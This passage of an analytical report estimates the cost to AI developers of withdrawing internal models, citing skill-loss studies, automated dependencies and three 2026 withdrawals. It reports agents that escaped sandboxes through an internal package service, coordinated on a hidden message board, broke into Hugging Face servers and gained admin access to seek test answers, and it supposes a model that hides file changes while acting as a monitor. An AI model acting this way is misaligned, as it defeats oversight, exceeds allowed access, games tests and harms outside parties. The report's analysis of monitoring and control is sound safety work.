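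With an uplift of 10, withdrawing all AI would cut labour by 90% in Cotra's simple model, but the rate at which researchers find better methods would fall by only about two thirds, because experiments would continue. Gains from training with more computing power would continue too. The split between labour and computing power may also change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling of progress as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already cancels out most of the benefit from extra labour, though he thinks it could do so later. Each further gain in staff output would then add less progress, and losing that gain would slow progress less.

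### The gap between the newest model and its predecessor

These estimates all describe AI as a whole. The cost formula depends on the gap between two particular models, which no developer has published for its own work.

The nearest published measurement is a small experiment by two METR researchers, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 had after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

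Because everyone did the same task, nobody could inflate the result by switching to easier or less valuable work. The speed-up also covers all of each person's working time on the task, including the parts they did themselves. If all of a developer's work resembled this task, going back to Opus 4.6 would cut output by about 45%, and a 20-day halt would lose the developer nine lab-days. Those figures are surely too high for a whole company. Agents should be good at speeding up a script, since they can measure after each attempt whether it has become faster, but meetings, hiring and choosing what to research are quite different.

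When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, it could also fall back on a later model than Opus 4.6. That model, Opus 4.8, may have been closer to Fable 5 on this task. METR's result therefore gives an idea of the gap between models more than one release apart, on one well-suited task.

Kwa notes that code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times in the next quarter, when they got Mythos Preview. In his simplest formula, uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.4, which suggests that returning to the older models would reduce researchers' output by about a third. That estimate could be too high, because staff may have become better at using agents in the meantime and the software around the models may have improved, and an older model put back into use today would benefit from both. But staff had Mythos Preview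 for only part of that quarter, which would make the estimate too low.

Dividing one model's self-reported uplift by the next model's doesn't solve the problem either. The surveys behind Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards had fewer than 20 participants each, while the one for Mythos Preview was a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system. A difference between their results could come from the model, the sample or the wording of the questions.

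Developers have had little reason to measure the gap between a new model and its predecessor. Under their safety policies, they assess whether AI as a whole is accelerating research. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. The answer to the first question is more useful for estimating what a developer would lose by withdrawing the model, but it doesn't compare the model with its predecessor. For a proper comparison, some staff would also have to keep using the older model when the company wants everyone on the new one. A company that did measure the gap might keep the result secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

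However, measuring it would not be especially difficult. When a new model is ready for internal use, the developer could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and leave the other half on the predecessor for four weeks. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because teammates share code, and those on the older model would otherwise benefit from what the newer one wrote. Afterwards, managers who didn't know which model each team had used could judge the value of the work. With the numbers from the worked example, the developer would lose about 1.4 lab-days by holding back half its teams for those 20 working days.

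Such a trial shows what a developer gains by introducing a model. The developer may lose more by withdrawing it if people have since built their work around it. To measure that loss, the developer has to take the model away from some people who already rely on it. METR has suggested something similar for its own survey, in which participants would face a real chance of losing their AI tools for a month. A developer could move randomly chosen teams back to the previous model, also for a month. Comparing the first few days with the later weeks would give an estimate of the temporary loss from switching, and the later weeks would show the continuing daily loss.

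## Why working without the model becomes harder over time

If a developer withdrew its agents after a week, its staff would go back to their old methods, because they would still know how to do everything the agents do. After two years, the same people may be out of practice, newer colleagues may never have learned those methods, and the company may have stopped maintaining whatever the agents replaced. The worked example allowed for this with a case in which staff without AI produce only 0.8 of their old output.

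Most of the human mechanisms matter mainly when a developer removes all its agents (step 6). If it only replaces the newest model with its predecessor (step 4), staff still have agents, so what they have forgotten about working by hand matters much less. Automated processes could still cause problems at step 4, because some of them may work properly only with one particular model.

### Skills that nobody learns

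A person may lack a skill because they are out of practice or because they never learned it, having always had a model do the work. For programmers, the best evidence is about the second cause.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and had them learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. All participants wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. Both groups had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. One group also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

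The group with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The chatbot group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people who worked by hand had more errors to fix. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Finding errors is the skill a company would need most if its staff had to maintain the agents' code themselves.

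The scores depended on how people used the chatbot. The four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the people who delegated everything may have cared less about learning Trio.

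The loss should be smaller for staff at a frontier developer, who use the same tools for months and have good reason to learn them, than for these participants, who had an hour and a flat fee. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chatbot does, because agents need less human involvement. Participants without AI also scored higher at every level of experience, so being a senior engineer may not help much when the tool is new.

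A developer that builds its own tools keeps introducing new ones. Suppose it replaces a randomly chosen fifth of its internal tools every six months, and staff use the new ones only through agents. After two years, staff would have hands-on knowledge of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the tools.

Easy access may add to the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without help, then with optional AI help, and then without help again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the last round. Since people chose whether to ask, the help may not fully explain their worse results. But the experiment would predict the heaviest use among people like OpenAI's researchers, who have no limit on their agent use.

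Very able programmers may be less affected. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in how they practised. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of it improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for the top student competitions. Frontier developers hire selectively, so their staff may be more like the second group. However, the proposed explanation is that contests without AI filter out people who let it replace their practice, and a company that lets applicants use AI in interviews would lose that filter.

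In an older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did no worse without it a week later. They had also spent part of their training modifying code by hand, so they were still practising. This fits the Trio study, in which people who kept thinking about the code learned about as much as those without AI.

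None of these studies measures how the skills of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are changing, and the companies' usage figures can't show this either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the general point that usage data mostly capture people applying skills they already have. A researcher who supervises ten agents well may be drawing on years of debugging by hand, experience that the next hire won't have.

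### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists only one study with direct evidence of this. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. They compared procedures from the three months before and the three months after four clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

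That is a fall of about a fifth in a very short time. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

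The Norwegian trial is better evidence on withdrawal because it took the tool away, but it doesn't rule out some loss of skill. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial also combined results from the months after the removal, which could hide a brief dip at the start.

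Neither result applies directly to programming. The colonoscopy system marks spots on a screen and leaves everything else to the doctor. Programmers may lose much more practice, because a coding agent can do the whole job. But they can usually look up what they have forgotten, while a doctor who overlooks a polyp has no second chance to find it during that procedure.

As a rough guide, if a programmer's unaided work declined as much as the Polish doctors' detection rate, it would fall to 0.79 of its old level, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. The Norwegian figures suggest hardly any decline. In the worked example, a 20-day halt without any AI loses ten and a half lab-days before any decline in skills. Even a decline to 0.8 adds only about two more, so most of the loss comes from losing the agents' help.

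### Work that people put off

Developers who can still do a task without AI may not want to. In METR's second productivity trial, 57 open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks, each before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

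Another developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A third compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. These developers had a median of ten years' experience in open-source work, so they could probably have done the tasks without AI. The lower pay in the second trial may also have made them less patient.

A developer's employees can't opt out of an internal halt, but they can often choose what to do first. They would probably postpone the tasks that are hardest without agents and catch up on other work, so the average daily loss overstates the harm of a short halt. In a longer halt, they run out of other work, and the postponed tasks start to hold up colleagues.

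Some people may ignore a ban. In the first pilot for the Trio study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter instructions in the next pilot, and about 25% still used it. Those participants were anonymous online workers, and a company can shut off access to its own model. But if it withdraws the model only for certain kinds of work (step 3), it relies partly on staff to follow the rule.

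### Code that nobody has read

Agents at Anthropic write code faster than people can review it, so the backlog of unread code can keep growing even if the agents never get faster. Suppose a team's agents write 8,000 lines a day and its people have time to read 3,000 of them carefully. After 100 working days, the team has 500,000 lines that nobody has read. Reading them at the same pace would take another 167 working days, even if the agents wrote nothing more.

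The team can keep working without reading all the code its agents write. Most code runs without attention, and people only have to understand the parts that break or that they want to change. Software companies have always had some code that nobody on the staff understands, usually because its author has left, but with agents there is more of it and it is newer. If agents wrote most of last month's code, people know least about the parts that change fastest and so break most often.

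The Trio study makes this more worrying, because people who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. Good records would help. Agents can write notes on what they changed and why, as Codex does when it sets up experiments at OpenAI, and a person can read the notes much faster than the code. The notes are less useful if the developer is withdrawing the model because it hid its changes.

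### Many agents for each person

A researcher running four agents at once has four pieces of work open. If the researcher loses the agents, they can continue one piece themselves, but the other three have to wait. Restarting those could take a while, because the agents handled the details and the researcher only checked in now and then.

Falling back on an older model also disrupts this way of working, because a person's attention limits how many agents they can supervise. Suppose each agent running on the newest model needs 15 minutes of a person's time per hour, so one person can supervise four. If the older model makes more mistakes and each agent needs 20 minutes, that person can supervise only three, and a quarter of the parallel work stops.

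### Help from colleagues

Agents also now provide help that researchers used to get from one another. In its September report, OpenAI said that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. One team stopped holding office hours so that it could spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also started fewer discussions in one of the main chat channels for technical support. As far as the company knows, they did not take their questions to another channel run by people.

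OpenAI presented this as good news, and it probably is for the researchers, who get answers immediately while the experts have more time for other work. But if OpenAI withdrew its agents, researchers would suddenly bring their questions back to teams that no longer set aside time for them. A team could restart its office hours within days if the people who know the answers were still there. It would take far longer if those people had moved to other projects or had also come to rely on agents for the details.

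Relying on the model also has a slower effect on shared knowledge. When one researcher helps another in a chat channel, the answer stays there for others to find, and Codex searches these channels when it sets up experiments. If researchers ask agents privately instead, the channels gradually fill with outdated advice, which would be less useful to a person or a fallback model. Similarly, the use of ChatGPT has reduced activity on public programming forums such as Stack Overflow.

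### Hiring and deadlines

A company that expects agents to stay will plan around them. Suppose a manager has work that would take 20 people without AI. With an uplift of 2, she hires 10 and promises the same delivery date. If the agents are then withdrawn, the team can do only half the promised work by that date. If the company had brought in agents without changing its plans, losing them would only have returned it to its original schedule.

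There is little public evidence on how developers make such plans. OpenAI's researchers said they would trade much of their team's headcount for frontier coding agents, but nobody has shown that the company hired fewer people as a result. OpenAI's long-term plans are clearer, since it intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could hardly reach that goal if it had to work without agents for long.

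Hiring is also the slowest of these changes to reverse. A developer can move a deadline in an afternoon, but it may need months to find experienced engineers, who would then have to learn a codebase that agents largely wrote.

### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a rare test of what happens when many programmers suddenly lose an AI tool. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Two economists at Monash University in Australia examined the effect on programmers in two studies, which reached rather different conclusions.

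Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a new software release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but the difference disappeared after that.

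The fall in releases was small in absolute terms, from about 2.4% of users on a given day to about 1.2%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did users without a listed organisation. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore thought programmers might have lost time getting around the ban.

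A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and no longer treated releases as their main measure. They found no significant effect on overall output. But users with newer accounts, whom they classed as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to be productive in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of these users' code.

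Italian users did become less likely to close issues (reported bugs or requests), and the effect was clearest among experienced users. When the economists compared people working on the same project, they also found some signs that experienced users produced less.

So the second paper removes the main evidence for a sharp fall in output. But it doesn't show that a frontier developer could withdraw its agents without much loss, because ChatGPT was far weaker than those agents. In one test from that period, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, which may be why beginners did better without it. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few people had built their work around it or had time to forget their skills.

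Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban was therefore more like switching to a fallback model than removing all AI. It suggests that people adapt quickly when they have a similar tool to switch to, at least if they haven't depended on the old one for long.

### Automated processes that call a model

When a model stops answering, staff notice and can decide what to do. An automated process that sends requests to that model can only do what its programmer specified for when no answer comes back.

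| Process | What the model does | What can happen when the model is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Grading in reinforcement learning | Scores attempts that simple software can't check, such as written explanations | The training run stops, or continues with a grader that rewards slightly different behaviour |
| Synthetic data | Writes or filters examples for training other models | The next training run waits or uses fewer examples |
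| Monitoring of training runs | Looks for crashes and odd results, and suggests fixes | People have to watch the run, including at night |
| Code review | Checks proposed changes for errors | Changes wait for a person or go in unread |
| Safety evaluations | Runs tests on a new model and scores its answers | Decisions about the new model wait, or rest on scores that aren't comparable with earlier ones |
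| Monitoring of other agents | Reads records of what agents did and flags anything suspicious | The agents stop, or they continue without the check |

Little is publicly known about which model a developer uses for each process, but agents are good enough to do some of the work, such as monitoring OpenAI's training runs.

The effect in the first minutes after a model is withdrawn depends on a choice a programmer may have made months before. If a code-review script treats a missing answer as a rejection, all changes stop and everyone notices. A script that treats it as approval lets work continue as usual, but without the check. Less work is lost that way, but it is more dangerous because the developer may not find out for days.

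Replacing the model doesn't always restore the process either. Suppose a developer uses its newest model to score safety tests and then has to switch to the fallback model. If the fallback is a stricter grader, a model under test will appear to have become less safe, even though it hasn't changed. The developer can solve this by having the fallback regrade some of the old answers and comparing the two sets of scores, but it has to do this before anyone relies on the new results.

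Processes that rely on a model tend to build on one another. For example, one team automates code review with a model, another builds a tool that assumes code has been reviewed, and a third lets its agents use that tool without supervision. The third team may not know that its work depends on the first team's model.

### How one withdrawal can stop other work

A hypothetical developer has three models. Its newest model, A, reads the records of all other agents' actions and passes suspicious cases to people. Most of those agents run on an older and cheaper model, B. The developer is also training a successor, C, with reinforcement learning. The developer's rules allow agents to run and training to continue only while the monitoring system is working. The safety team then discovers that A has been changing files and hiding the changes, and the developer withdraws A.

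The staff who use A directly lose their tool immediately. The monitoring system also stops, because it calls A. B's agents then have to pause, even though nothing is wrong with B, because nothing is reading their records. C's training run has to pause for the same reason. If the developer had estimated the loss by counting A's users, it would have missed most of it.

Developers already make work depend on checks of this kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it extended its monitoring and tightened security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists close monitoring of internally deployed models among the company's safeguards. Rules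 like these make sense, but under them, losing a check can stop work unrelated to the original fault.

The hypothetical developer could use B as the monitor instead, but how well that works depends on which agents B has to watch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. The reviewing model's accuracy in detecting the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. B might therefore monitor other copies of B well enough, but it would probably miss more of what a stronger C does.

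A weaker monitor can also create more work for people. Suppose agents produce 10,000 records a day and model A flags 100, the most the safety team can check. Model B, the weaker monitor, has to flag 300 to catch the same share of real problems. The team can then check only a third of the flagged records, unless the developer hires more reviewers or runs a third as many agents.

Because A is hardest to replace as the monitor, the developer is under pressure to keep it in that role even while banning it from ordinary work. But monitoring is among the worst jobs for a model suspected of hiding what it does. The developer would also have to doubt A's earlier work, such as the code it approved and the training attempts it graded. It would want to check all of that again, but would have only a weaker model and people who are already busy to do it.

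The problem is smaller if all the agents run on A, because withdrawing A removes the agents along with the monitor. It is also smaller if the developer withdraws A because of a legal order or a stolen password, since it then has no particular reason to distrust A's past reviews. And if the developer has already tested B as a monitor, it can switch to B in hours.

### What works against growing dependence

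People can relearn skills, and a halt gives them practice. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after losing AI as before they had it, and the Italian programmers' release rate recovered within days. Someone with ten years of experience would presumably relearn the work faster than a beginner could learn it. Relearning helps less with things nobody on the staff ever knew, such as how an agent-built tool works, but an engineer who has built similar tools can usually figure it out.

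A developer that keeps a capable fallback model can also ask it to explain code that no person has read, find the fault and propose a fix. This removes most of the problem with unread code, except where only the newest model could have written or understood it. The fallback model's explanations are also easier to check than code it writes, since a person can test whether an explanation matches what the program does. The fallback is less reassuring if the newest model may have hidden flaws on purpose, because a weaker model might not find them.

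Developers replace their models often, which is the strongest reason to expect dependence on any one model to stay limited. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company had also released Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 by September. With each new model, teams have to adjust their instructions and retest their tools. A company that does this every few months has a good reason to make the choice of model a simple setting. Its staff also have little time to get used to any particular model, although they keep getting more used to agents in general.

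Developers can also reassign computing power quickly. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra's training and experiments lost over the following week. That figure doesn't show whether the replacement work was as valuable.

Still, upgrading a model is easier than withdrawing one. Teams can plan an upgrade, run both models side by side and keep the old one for anything that breaks. The new model is usually better too, so most tasks that worked before still work. In a withdrawal, the developer moves to a weaker model, perhaps overnight, and some tasks that staff have only recently handed to agents will fail. The longer the newest model has been in use, the more of these tasks there are, and the longer it has been since anyone tested the company's tools with the old model.

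## Three withdrawals in 2026 and what they cost

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost the use of some of their own models at short notice. Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June because of a government order, and OpenAI restricted several models in July and August after a security incident. The US government's effort to stop using Anthropic's products, which began in February, is a useful comparison because it shows a customer withdrawing over months instead of hours. OpenAI described its losses only as "great cost and delays", and Anthropic's posts about the June order don't discuss lost work. Any estimate of the losses therefore has to rely on other evidence, mainly dates and computing power.

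### The incident behind OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training several research models it didn't intend to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's commands. Many of the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that they used to install software packages.

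On May 12, an agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got Artifactory, which had its own internet connection, to send a request to the outside world. Agents then shared such tricks through their notes.

One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem didn't know about the message board. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking skills, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

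Most of the agents involved ran on a prototype that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, and on July 11 and 12 they used previously unknown flaws to take over servers at Hugging Face. They then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the cause.

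OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its hacking tests once, in early July, without finding out what was wrong. The company blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone was in a hurry to get a useful model back, so the early restart isn't evidence that dependence cut the halt short. But a developer that ends one halt too soon may have to go through a longer one, and the formula for a single halt leaves out that added delay.

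### What OpenAI switched off

On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, it shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated environments for running programs. Much reinforcement learning depends on running code, so the shutdown affected far more than the work on the prototype.

OpenAI later restored the service with significant new restrictions. It reported in September that the computing power going into reinforcement learning still stayed well down while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Teams could run code again, but this part of the loss continued because their existing setups no longer fitted the restored service.

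OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. The pause that made the headlines lasted two weeks, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, more than five weeks after the shutdown. Other research continued throughout. If later plans depended on the largest run, its delay could set OpenAI back more than anything else in the episode, but OpenAI hasn't said how far its schedule slipped.

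Some of the losses will outlast the pause. OpenAI extended the automated monitoring of its models, and it estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a previously unmonitored task would have about a sixth less computing power for its own work. The average loss is smaller because OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs. The extra monitoring is probably worth the lost computing power, since OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

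OpenAI probably lost very little by giving up the prototype as a tool. The company describes it as a research model and discusses its behaviour in training and tests, but not any help it gave staff with their daily work. Securing the systems that all the other models shared was a larger burden.

### Where Astra's computing power went

Astra had no part in the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI restricted it because its hacking skills were possibly critical, and from August 7 allowed work with it only in research environments with higher security.

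OpenAI then published an unusual measurement of where the computing power went. In the week after August 7, the number of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of Astra's decline.

These percentages have different bases, but they are enough to work out how large Astra's share was. If other models had x times as many GPUs as Astra before the restriction, then

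0.172x = 0.85 × 0.592

which makes x about 2.9. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs. For every 100 GPUs in use before the restriction, the change was roughly this:

| | Before August 7 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2%, but the table counts chips, not results, so the loss to OpenAI's research could have been larger. Researchers had presumably thought Astra was the best use of the chips that later moved to other models. If those chips then did work worth half as much as before, the loss would be almost 9% of the value of all this work. If the new work was worthless, the loss would be 15%. Researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the chips, but those uses may not have been very good.

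The 59.2% fall also started from an unusual level. Computing power for reinforcement learning had already dropped after July 20, and most of what Astra used between then and August 6 went into testing safety and security fixes. The figures cover only one week, when researchers could turn to experiments they had already been meaning to run. Those experiments might run out after a month or two.

The main limitation of these figures as a measure of dependence is that they cover training and studying Astra but not using it for work. A researcher who had been debugging code with Astra and had to go back to an older agent might have lost hours every day, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning would not reflect that loss.

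OpenAI reported heavy agent use and a record number of experiments per person for August. This is indirect evidence that the security measures didn't take agents away from most researchers for long. The figures don't show how much of the use involved Astra, or whether researchers would have done more without the restrictions.

The delay to Astra itself seems to have been fairly short. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI announced the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with access starting with selected organisations. That was less than four weeks after the restriction, although OpenAI may have planned to release it earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests the delay may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

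OpenAI concludes that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a developer adds new controls. This seems right, and it makes restricting a single model less disruptive than it looks. But it applies much better to chips than to people, because a GPU works equally fast on whichever model it runs, while a researcher who switches to another agent has to find out what the new one can't do.

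### Anthropic's 18 days without its newest models

Anthropic's case is closer to a withdrawal as this report uses the term, because the order directly concerned who could use the models, including inside the company.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official says the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back.

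The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even within the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

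Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Better access controls would have made this withdrawal much smaller.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* puts the interruption at 18 days.

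### What happened to Anthropic's own staff

The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it is hard to establish which employees stopped using the models. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment when Reuters asked whether foreign-born staff would lose access, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Outlook Business mentions reports that the shutdown affected some employees, but doesn't say how many or what they could no longer do.

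The letter that eased the block on Mythos 5 provides better evidence. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department says Anthropic no longer needs a licence to provide the model "to Anthropic's foreign national employees". The department evidently thought the company had needed one until then, so foreign employees should have been without the model for two weeks. The law may have been less clear. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether merely letting a foreigner use Fable 5 counts as an export of technology, though its argument doesn't cover employees who work directly with the model's weights. Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide and faced penalties for getting it wrong, so it probably didn't rely on that argument.

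Anthropic announced that it was removing access "for all users", but it did so because it couldn't tell customers' nationalities apart. A company knows much more about its employees, so Anthropic could have kept the models running for American staff, at least once it had sorted out their accounts. It isn't clear from either of its posts about the order whether it did.

Neither post reports any effect on the staff's work either, but the cost formula gives an idea of its possible size. There were about ten working days between June 12 and June 26. The worked example put the daily loss from using a fallback model at 0.136 lab-days. METR's experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 implies a daily loss of about 0.44 lab-days if all work resembled the task it tested. The table assumes that 30% of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals, since the actual share isn't known.

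| Who lost the newest model for ten working days | Loss with the worked example's gap (lab-days) | Loss with the gap from METR's experiment (lab-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of staff | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| All staff | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because staff could fall back on Opus 4.8 and may have had an even better model. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cisco and the security company Dragos both confirmed that they still had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February. If the staff could also still use it, many of them would have been returning to a tool they had used a few weeks or months earlier, and their instructions and scripts for it would still have been fairly up to date.

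On the other hand, the table assumes that the people who lost access were average. The loss would be higher if foreign nationals are concentrated in research, or if whole teams had to stop using the newest model because one member couldn't. LBC names three prominent Anthropic staff who were born abroad (co-founder Chris Olah, researcher Andrej Karpathy and philosopher Amanda Askell), though Reuters couldn't determine their citizenship. A mixed team would also have had to decide, for example, whether a foreign employee could work on a shared tool that called Fable 5 in the background.

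The order also took up staff time for reasons unrelated to losing a tool. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, according to Fortune (2026), and spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and training a new filter. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product. Employees may not have noticed the change if they use the model without that filter.

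Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that something similar could happen again, and discussed the order as a threat to its sales and reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). In the same document, Anthropic states that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Together, these statements imply that the next such order could disrupt the company's own work more than the last one did.

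Anthropic may already have the data to measure the effect of the June order, because it counts the code each engineer merges per day. If only foreign nationals lost the models, it could compare the change in their output after June 12 with the change in their American colleagues' output over the same days. This would be one of the few comparisons in which neither the company nor the employees chose who kept the newest model. The results would be noisy, since two weeks is short and teammates share code, but better than anything available now.

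### The US government gives up Claude

In February 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

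The department had time to stop using Anthropic's models. LBC reported in June that the blacklisting was to take effect later in the year. In mid-June, more than three months after the president's order, the department wrote on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the models.

At that pace, the remaining third would have taken roughly another two months. It may well have taken longer, because organisations with many tasks to move usually start with the easy ones. The figure also counts all workflows equally, whether they summarise emails or plan military operations. The department was openly feuding with Anthropic, so it had good reason to make leaving look easy. Yet even by its own account, it had not finished after several months, despite its determination and the president's backing.

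Other parts of the government apparently didn't give up Anthropic's models completely. Outlook Business lists the US government among the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, well after the president's order. The Commerce Department also tested Anthropic's models before release. Agencies can test a model or use it to find security flaws without relying on it for their daily work, so these uses don't necessarily show that they had become dependent on Claude. But they suggest that the government was reluctant to go without the most capable model available, even while it was trying to get rid of the company that made it.

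The order's legal status kept changing as well. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against the company. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. This makes the withdrawal hard to plan, since the department could spend months moving its remaining workflows and then have a court decide that it had no right to exclude Anthropic.

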